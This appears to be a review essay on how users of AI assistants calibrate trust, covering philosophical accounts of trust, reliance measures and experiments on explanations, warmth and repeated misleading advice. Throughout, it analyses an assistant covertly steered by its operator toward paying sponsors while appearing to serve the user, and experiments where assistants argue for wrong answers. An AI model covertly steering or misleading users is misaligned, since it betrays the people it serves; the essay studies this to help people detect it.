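# Trust calibration in users of AI assistants, and how commercial incentives and labels change it

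## Trust, reliance and the AI assistant as an adviser

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and gives advice in conversation, using ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People ask assistants about symptoms, tax forms, laptops and holidays, and must decide each time how far to follow the answer. Their trust is calibrated when they follow good answers and disregard bad ones.

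Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two flights to book, and it recommends the one that costs $40 more, mentioning its shorter connection. That flight may be the better choice, or the assistant may have misread the timetable. Or the company behind the assistant may earn a commission on bookings with that airline, and may have arranged for the assistant to favor it. The user sees the same answer in all three cases.

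The company in this example is the operator, the business that runs the assistant and decides what to train or instruct it to do. Training changes the model itself. It costs less to shape answers with a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the conversation begins and normally hidden from the user. The operator may use it to tell the model to keep its answers short, decline legal questions, or mention a partner airline first. The law offers the user limited protection. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on the design of conversational agents, points out that an assistant has no fiduciary duty to its user, meaning the duty of loyalty that a trustee or guardian has. If the user and an advertiser want different things, the assistant could favour the advertiser without the user's knowledge.

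### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of confidence in the assistant's competence, its motives, or both. Reliance is what the user does, which here means paying for the recommended flight. Trustworthiness is how far the assistant deserves trust on a given kind of question, and it does not depend on how the user feels. An assistant can deserve a good deal of trust on visa rules and very little on airlines.

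A widely used definition from management research similarly separates attitude from action. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor it. Actually taking the risk is a further step. They also distinguished trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his behavior is predictable, but that predictability stops employees from bringing it to him.

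The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust is reliance on another person's good will, as distinct from their habits, their fear or motives unrelated to you. People who trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, by contrast, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

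Later philosophers often shorten this to the claim that every breach of trust is a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a paper on this misreading, restores the middle term, being let down, with the example of a journal editor. An author who promises the editor an article and never delivers it lets the editor down, but one who writes it and sends it to a rival journal betrays the editor, because their arrangement depended on loyalty. In the flight example, a misread timetable is a disappointment, or a let-down if the operator had promised careful checking. A hidden commission is closer to betrayal, at least for a user who took the assistant to be working for them.

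The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry lists several well-known problems with Baier's account. For example, people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster depends on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Good will is therefore probably neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Most philosophers in the debate still accept that the reasons behind someone's conduct matter to trust in a way they do not matter to reliance.

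### Competence and motive

Mayer and his co-authors named three grounds on which people judge someone trustworthy. Ability is skill, which they stress is specific to a domain. A company may trust an engineer with a technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do you good "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is adherence to principles you find acceptable, and a party whose only principle is profit at any cost would normally lack it.

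A person can have some of the three qualities (ability, benevolence and integrity) without the others, as Mayer and colleagues show with a would-be mentor. You might not tell a very able manager with a spotless reputation about your mistakes if that manager had no particular attachment to you, because they might use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A kind manager who does not understand the company is no safer, because they could wreck your career while trying to help.

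For someone reading an assistant's answer, these grounds come down to whether the assistant is competent and whose interest it serves. The first depends on ability and the second on benevolence and integrity, either of which could protect the user. An operator might care about its customers, or it might just keep to a rule against taking money for recommendations. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues draw almost the same distinction in the chapter on trust in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Competence trust is the belief that an assistant can do what people expect of it, and alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives and commitments towards the user.

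This reduction is convenient, but users' own judgements do not group quite so neatly. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant embedded in a Reddit page and asked them to rate it. Users judged its ability, integrity and benevolence separately, but their judgements of ability and integrity were the most closely related. Users who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three, and the association was strongest for ability (0.65 standardised, against 0.36 for benevolence). Those who saw it as more personlike rated it higher on benevolence (0.34), but seeing it that way had almost no further association with ability or integrity.

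These correlations come from one brief encounter, so they do not establish that a personlike manner causes people to believe an assistant has good intentions. If it does, users are judging whose interest the assistant serves by its manner, which carries no information about commissions.

### Three hard cases

Some users rely on an assistant without trusting it. A traveller stuck at an airport at midnight, with no ticket desk open, may book whatever the assistant suggests despite doubting it. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives the example of a climber who has nothing else to hold and grabs the hand of a partner whose grip the climber does not trust. The paper classes this as trusting behaviour without the attitude of trust. If "trust" means only the attitude, the climber relies on the partner without trusting them. Baier had noticed the same thing in shoppers who keep buying from the local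 store after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have no choice.

Reliance of this kind can be sensible. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) describes a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the adviser but no reason to trust him.

Heavy use of an assistant is weak evidence of trust in it. Researchers also have difficulty inferring trust, because the easiest thing to observe is whether people followed the advice. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false answers from AI systems. Nearly all of the experiments measured reliance, but few measured the steps before it, which the paper separates into scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) and verification (checking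 it). A user can suspect an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it without finding an error.

A user may also trust the model but distrust the company. This is coherent if the user is judging the model's competence, just as someone can think a bank's app is well made and the bank is greedy. But it is hard to trust the model's motives while distrusting the company's, because the company decides how to train and instruct the model and can rewrite its system prompt at any time.

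However, people do lose sight of the company. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice assistants, describes a participant who would trust the device to watch over her while she slept and trusted it more than many people. A technology company, app developers and perhaps the relative who had set up the account were all behind that one device. When she could think of it as a hub that passes information to others, she judged some of those flows appropriate and others not.

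Surveys of trust in brands also leave it unclear what people mean by trust. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that between 35 and 37 per cent of each major platform's users trust AI in general, so general trust hardly distinguishes one platform's users from another's. Yet respondents ranked particular platforms by trust in a stable order. Such a ranking mixes confidence in a product's answers with confidence in the firm that sells it.

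Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though correct information was elsewhere on its website.

An operator's good intentions do not guarantee that an assistant's advice is safe. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on forum posts in which non-experts discuss their ailments. Its advice would sound convincing but be unsafe, even though nobody intended harm.

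The hardest case for a user is a competent assistant built to serve someone else's interests. The same chapter describes someone who regards an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit their tastes, when its developers have built it to favour airlines and hotels that pay to reach the user. Its competence doesn't help the user and may make things worse, since a capable assistant can find attractive reasons to choose the sponsor's flight without saying anything false. Pritchard compares this to a car salesman who sees that a customer is badly mistaken about a car's condition and does not correct them.

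*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which applies the law of loyalty to AI developers, holds that a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty whether or not it produces harm. On this view, the conflict matters even if the sponsor's flight really was the best one. Pritchard's paper suggests a reason that does not depend on law. He distinguishes reliability, a high rate of success, from safety, which means that success could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute may open 99 times in 100 and still have a flaw that nearly jams it on every jump. Similarly, an assistant that always recommends the sponsor's airline, on routes where that airline usually happens to be best, would have an excellent record, but a price change could make the same recommendation bad advice.

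An operator's wish to keep its customers may not stop it from neglecting their interests. In the political theorist Russell Hardin's theory of trust, trustworthy people look after your interests because they want the relationship to last. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone can keep a relationship going while neglecting the other person's interests in ways that person cannot detect. That seems right, and it fits the flight example well. Baier had a similar reservation about a shopkeeper whose customers may trust him to want them unharmed as long as this does not interfere with his profits.

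### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting an AI system at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that people can only rely on such systems, because the systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what they do. On this view, calling them trustworthy also shifts responsibility away from the people who make them. Pritchard reaches the same conclusion on narrower grounds. He argues that a trustworthy informant must at least present what they believe to be true, and that generative AI believes none of what it produces because it does not understand it. This makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He acknowledges that the premise about understanding is disputed.

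Others defend using the word "trust" for AI systems. *Keep Trusting* proposes a framework in which the notion applies legitimately and captures what is ethically at stake in the design and use of these systems. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, supports the claim that people can appropriately trust a system nobody can explain if they have sound inductive grounds. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a position in between, treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of it. Roughly, the less monitoring a person's reliance needs, the more trust it contains.

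Research on users doesn't have to settle whether trust in AI is appropriate. Even Pritchard grants that people often trust generative AI much as they trust a person, and that trust leads them to act on its advice, for example by booking a flight. The assistant's operator is also made up of people, who have motives and can be held accountable for them.

### Where the field comes from

Research on trust calibration began with machines that weren't used to sell anything. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field two of its basic terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly, and disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed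 to step in, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See aimed for appropriate reliance. They argued that trust matters because it guides people's reliance when a system is too complex for them to understand fully. Both of their examples concern the automation's competence rather than commercial incentives.

Psychologists have also studied advice between people. In their standard experiment, a "judge" who has to make a decision receives an adviser's opinion and can use or ignore it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that judges rely more on advisers who have been accurate before. In some experiments, judges adjusted their reliance even when nobody told them the right answers, for instance when an adviser's guesses were much worse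 than their own. But the advisers were nearly all human, and their advice was usually a number or a choice between two options. Studies of advice from computers found that people trusted it too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

A third source is the epistemology of testimony, which studies when a hearer may believe what a speaker tells them. Dan Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways listeners guard against misinformation. How much vigilance is compatible with trust is an open question. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses whether someone who monitors another person past a certain threshold still trusts them at all. If the user choosing between two flights checked every recommendation against the airlines' own sites, they would catch a misread timetable, but they would lose most of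 the time they had saved by asking and still not learn about the commission.

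## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a user trusts an excellent assistant and a poor one about equally, the user's trust has low resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system. For example, a user who believes an assistant about visas but doubts it about flights has functionally specific trust.

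The definition becomes exact if trust and trustworthiness share a scale, for instance the percentage of answers a user expects to be right and the percentage that are right. For each kind of question *k*:

$$\text{gap}_k = \text{trust}_k - \text{trustworthiness}_k$$

A positive gap is overtrust. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, computes this kind of gap from moment to moment and counts trust as calibrated while the gap stays within a threshold. Designers can set a lower threshold where the risks are higher. "Right" here has to mean best for the user, so a steered recommendation counts as wrong even if every statement in it is true.

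### The level of reliance and discrimination

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or reject it.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows it | Correct reliance | Overreliance |
| User rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Each kind of error has its own rate:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers followed}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

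The level of reliance is the share of the assistant's answers that the user follows. Discrimination is the share of right answers followed minus the share of wrong answers followed. Someone who follows 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones relies heavily on the assistant but doesn't discriminate at all.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same level of reliance can produce very different results. For example, an AI might answer seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person might follow seven of its answers and reject the other three. If the person follows the seven correct answers, they get all ten questions right. If the three answers they reject are all correct, they get four right. If they choose at random which seven to follow, they get 5.8 right on average.

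Final accuracy alone can be just as misleading. In a second example from the same paper, two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first lowers the share of advice people follow from 50% to 30%, and all the advice they still follow is correct. The second raises that share to 90%, but the only advice people still reject is correct. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would rate the two explanations as equally good.

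*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped anyone tell the two apart. When most advice is right, following more of it raises appropriate reliance even if people are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

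### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 questions, 80 of them ordinary and 20 about shopping. The assistant is right on 90% of the ordinary questions. It is right on only 40% of the shopping questions, because its operator steers it towards sponsors. Overall, it gets 80% right (72 ordinary questions and 8 shopping questions). The user alone would be right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, regardless of whether the assistant is right. When the user rejects the assistant's answer, they use their own.

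| What the user does | Answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |
| Rejects a fifth of answers at random | 80 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 76% |
| Sets aside only the shopping answers | 80 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 84% |

The second and third rows could be the effects of two labels that produce the same level of reliance. One label makes the user warier of everything, so they reject a fifth of the answers at random. They keep 64 of the assistant's right answers and get 12 of the other 20 questions right themselves, for a total of 76. The other label makes them reject the shopping answers. They then keep 72 right answers and again get 12 right themselves, for a total of 84.

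A user who expects 80% of all answers to be right is correct on average, but underestimates the accuracy of ordinary answers by 10 points and overestimates that of shopping answers by 40. The two errors cancel out when weighted by the number of questions. This user can be exploited on shopping questions, and general improvements to the assistant will not help. If its accuracy on ordinary questions rose to 95%, its average would rise to 84% and the user would have good reason to trust it more, but its shopping advice would be no better.

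Lowering trust does not necessarily improve its calibration. The label that makes the user warier of everything lowers accuracy by four percentage points, and the user still follows 16 of the 20 shopping answers, so the sponsors keep four-fifths of their influence. Rejecting more answers at random would lower accuracy further, because each rejection replaces an answer that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time.

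The 84% figure assumes that the user judges shopping questions better than the steered assistant does. A user who was right on only 40% of those questions would gain nothing by setting the assistant's answers aside, and a user who did worse than that would do better to follow even the steered advice.

### Measures that start from the user's own answer

The two-by-two table leaves out what the user would have done without the assistant. If the user would have chosen the same flight alone, it is hard to say that they relied on the assistant. In most experiments, participants therefore answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this method.

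For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If a user guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, hears 800 from the assistant and settles on 700, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of zero means the user ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. The measure can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment on disclaimers and other aids, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) report a participant who started at 600, received advice of 544 and then answered 4,480. That gives a weight of −69.3, and they dropped such outliers.

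To count how often people relied on the advice, researchers also have to choose a cut-off. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice, people relied on it in 79.7% of trials. When they counted only nearly complete adoption, the figure fell to 32.7%. The weight also measures influence without regard to accuracy, so it can be as high for bad advice as for good advice.

For questions with discrete answers, a simple equivalent is the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. It too ignores who was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split it into two measures that take this into account:

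$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switched to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user kept their right answer}}{\text{cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong}}$$

AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge would score 1 on each. In the worked example, a user who follows every answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. A user who rejects a fifth of the answers at random scores 0.8 and 0.2, while one who sets aside the shopping answers scores 0.9 and 0.6. The targeted label leads to higher scores than the general one on both measures.

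Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged 16 reviews with AI advice that was right half the time, and some also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87%, at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance changed little (71.87% without highlighting, 69.45% with it). Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the high self-reliance in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

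That reading seems too generous. A self-reliance score of 71.87% means that people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.13% of the time, and they took up right advice 29.59% of the time. They mostly stuck to their first answers. This shows up in the ratio that Bo and colleagues use, which divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people were no more likely to switch to right advice than to wrong advice. The ratio is about 1.05 for Schemmer's first group and about 1.27 for the group with highlighted words.

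Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer has a drawback. People may cling to an answer they have already given, and working through the problem alone may make them harder to mislead. Someone who asks an assistant to find a flight has usually not chosen one already, so these experiments may understate how readily people follow assistants in ordinary use.

### Separating the two kinds of loss

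A user can lose accuracy by following the assistant too often or too seldom, or by following it on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own, and then compare four scores:

- *B* is the score the person actually achieves.
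- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better bet.
- *R*₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better.
- *R*ₘ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

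The denominator is the most that choosing between the two answers could add. In the worked example, where each question has two possible answers and the user knows only what kind of question it is, *R* is 84 and *R*₀ is 80. The ideal user would side with the assistant in about 76% of disagreements. The user who rejects a fifth of answers at random sides with it in 80%, close to the ideal, but still gets the worst score of the three. This user loses 8 points, about 0.6 from the level of reliance and 7.4 from poor discrimination.

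The split counts all 4 points lost by the user who follows everything as reliance loss, because someone who never rejects an answer has no choices left to get wrong. Relying on the assistant less would not be enough to improve this user's result, since doing so at random lowers it from 80 to 76.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis found that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The main estimate probably exaggerates this, since it gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, but Guo and colleagues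 report that their conclusions held under a more conservative method.

Counting errors also gives a bad flight recommendation and a bad tax answer the same weight. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines calibrated reliance as choosing whatever minimises expected cost, including the cost of checking. Suppose 60% of an assistant's flight recommendations are wrong and each mistake costs $40. A check that always found the better flight would be worth $24. If only 10% of its tax answers are wrong but each mistake costs $1,000, the same kind of check is worth $100. A user can reasonably trust the tax answers more and still check them more often. Chu and Huang tested AI models as the ones deciding whether to trust, so their results don't show how well people make this tradeoff.

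### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust itself by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including one about competence (that the AI could provide reliable support) and one about motive (that it would keep their best interests in mind). Someone who thinks an assistant is highly competent but entirely self-serving could get the same middling score as someone who is unsure about both.

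People's ratings of their own trust and reliance predict their behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. In Schemmer's study, highlighting words changed how often people followed correct advice, but average trust barely changed (4.45 without highlighting, 4.40 with it).

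Some of the divergence is to be expected. Lee and See point out that people may trust a system but lack the time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. People's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they use it. A single rating at the end of a session cannot show which answers the person believed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly criticises much research for recording trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can do.

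A questionnaire could perfectly predict how much people rely on an AI and still not measure calibration. In Schemmer's experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice both when it was right and when it was wrong. Satisfaction doesn't measure calibration either. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched with a language model enjoyed the experience more even when their decisions were less accurate.

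### Whether users can be expected to calibrate

To measure calibration or discrimination, a researcher has to know the right answers. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that for many real decisions nobody knows them. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the shorter path, and the hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the path's length, but might have done better to turn back or wait for the fog to clear. Asking whether to trust the tool did not bring up those options. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits problems whose options and outcomes are known in advance. They add that an AI can change what its user wants, which also changes the standard for judging its advice.

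Both objections apply to shopping. Researchers can check whether an assistant found the cheapest direct flight, but they have no correct answer against which to check its choice of "the best holiday for this family". If an assistant persuades a traveller to care about airport lounges, it also changes which flight counts as best. The 40% in the worked example depends on a fact that would be hard to establish.

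Even when a question has a right answer, the user doesn't know how often the assistant is right on that kind of question. Guo's ideal decision-maker scores 84 because it does know. A user who knew only that the assistant was right 80% of the time overall could do no better than follow every answer and score 80. The four-point difference is the value of knowing the assistant's accuracy on each kind of question, which the operator is much better placed to know than the user.

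It would therefore be unfair to blame users for failing to meet this standard unaided. The standard can still be used to test a label, by checking whether people who saw the label moved closer to 84 or to 76. Meeting it also takes less knowledge than it first appears to. The user in the example does not need to know the 40% figure, only that their own judgement is more likely to be right on shopping questions. Such knowledge can help because, as Schemmer and colleagues explain, people can learn to spot systematic errors, unlike random ones, which have no pattern. Steering produces systematic errors because it favours whoever pays.

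Users may not easily see which kinds of question an assistant deserves less trust on. A conversation about poor sleep may end with a mattress recommendation, for example, and it is not obvious when it became a shopping question. Telling people where an AI system tends to fail may help. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. But none of the studies they reviewed compared one category of content with another in the same design, so it is unknown whether people scrutinise an assistant more closely on the kinds of question where it deserves less trust.

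## How users come to trust an assistant, and whether experience corrects them

Users seldom know how often an assistant is right on a given kind of question, so they base much of their trust on what they already believe about machines and on how an answer reads. Experience could correct a mistaken first impression, but only if users find out which answers were wrong.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

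Early experiments on advice from computers seemed to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, such as how well business-school applicants would do. People who had watched the model at work were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what they called algorithm appreciation. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

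The main difference is that Dietvorst's participants had watched the model make mistakes, while Logg's generally had no record of its performance. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. In Logg's experiments, the algorithm's appeal weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on it less than lay people did.

Users who ask an assistant about flights are closer to Logg's participants. These users ask because they have no answer of their own, and they have rarely noticed the assistant making a mistake.

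### Confidence and length

People may initially trust a machine more than a person partly because they read more confidence into its choices. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The same statistical rules generated both sets of choices and response times. On a scale from 0 to 100, observers rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap also appeared when the task was picking the more populous of two countries, but not when it was naming the emotion on a face. In a related experiment, people were more willing to change their own answer on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

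The two agents performed identically, so the extra confidence came from expectations rather than accuracy. In another experiment, participants first watched one algorithm choose correctly 79% of the time and another 54% of the time. The researchers then set both to 65% and stopped showing which choices were right, but participants still judged the previously better algorithm to be more confident. An assistant that has answered ordinary questions well might likewise keep users' trust when the conversation turns to products. These agents only made choices, so the experiments do not show how much expectations add to the confidence people see in a fluent written answer.

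A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. This probability is some indication of whether the answer is right, but users normally don't see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge, from the model's written explanation alone, how likely each of 40 answers was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

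The researchers measured discrimination using the area under the curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

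These models are long out of date, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Current assistants would make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but a lower error rate does not help users spot the errors that remain.

In a second round, the researchers varied the wording. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and it gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People trusted the answers more when the model sounded surer. They also trusted longer answers more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

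An assistant's expressed confidence can be made to track its accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data using only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could see which of the model's answers were doubtful but had no better answers of their own. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people went along with the model 82% of the time. When they departed from it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

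A shopper may well have better judgement to rely on than someone answering a physics exam question. But the model's internal probability is an estimate of whether a statement is correct, and an assistant steered towards a sponsor's laptop could be justifiably certain of every statement it makes about that laptop.

### Explanations, sources and warmth

Longer answers usually contain more justification, and people respond to that too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant named Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. An explanation here means reasons to believe the answer,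 which need not describe how the model arrived at it.

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding either one made people more confident in their final answer and less likely to ask a follow-up question. An explanation can therefore discourage users from asking the question that would have exposed an error.

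Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the two cues differ because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But a source indicates accuracy only if it supports what the assistant wrote, and Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements. Even accurate sources wouldn't necessarily reveal that an assistant is steering users toward a sponsor's product, since the sponsor's own product page may support every claim the assistant makes about it.

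Contradictions within an explanation were a better clue. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained statements that could not all be true, and people followed these answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none. A contradiction guarantees that something in the explanation is false, but the other nine explanations contained no contradictions. The three contradictions arose naturally when the researchers generated the text, so those questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

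An assistant's warmth doesn't indicate how accurate it is, but it may still affect how much users rely on it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. About half the participants used a neutral version of the chatbot, while the rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

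The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly the same but fell just short of statistical significance, as did a smaller estimate for all answers together. The similarity of the estimates for right and wrong answers gives little support to Yazan and colleagues' conclusion that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. If warmth has any effect, it probably makes people rely on the chatbot more overall. The experiment found no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

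The same participants rated how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. These ratings predicted whether participants agreed with its answer better than any other factor, including whether the answer was right. Participants were much less likely to accept an answer when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, but this was true of right answers almost as much as wrong ones, so their sense of its limits did little to help them tell the two apart. They gave the ratings after answering, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

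### Learning from good and bad advice

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn to rely less on an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether a billiard ball would be smoother than the Earth shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

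The researchers assigned the assistant an answer to argue for in each conversation. Over the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so twice and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The instructions warned participants that the assistant might not always be correct and asked them to think critically.

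The table gives the share of people who ended the fifth conversation with the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistant, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: assistant, 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: assistant, 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: assistant, 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
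| 3: one-line hint, 103 students | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, 114 students | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: assistant, 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person, 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

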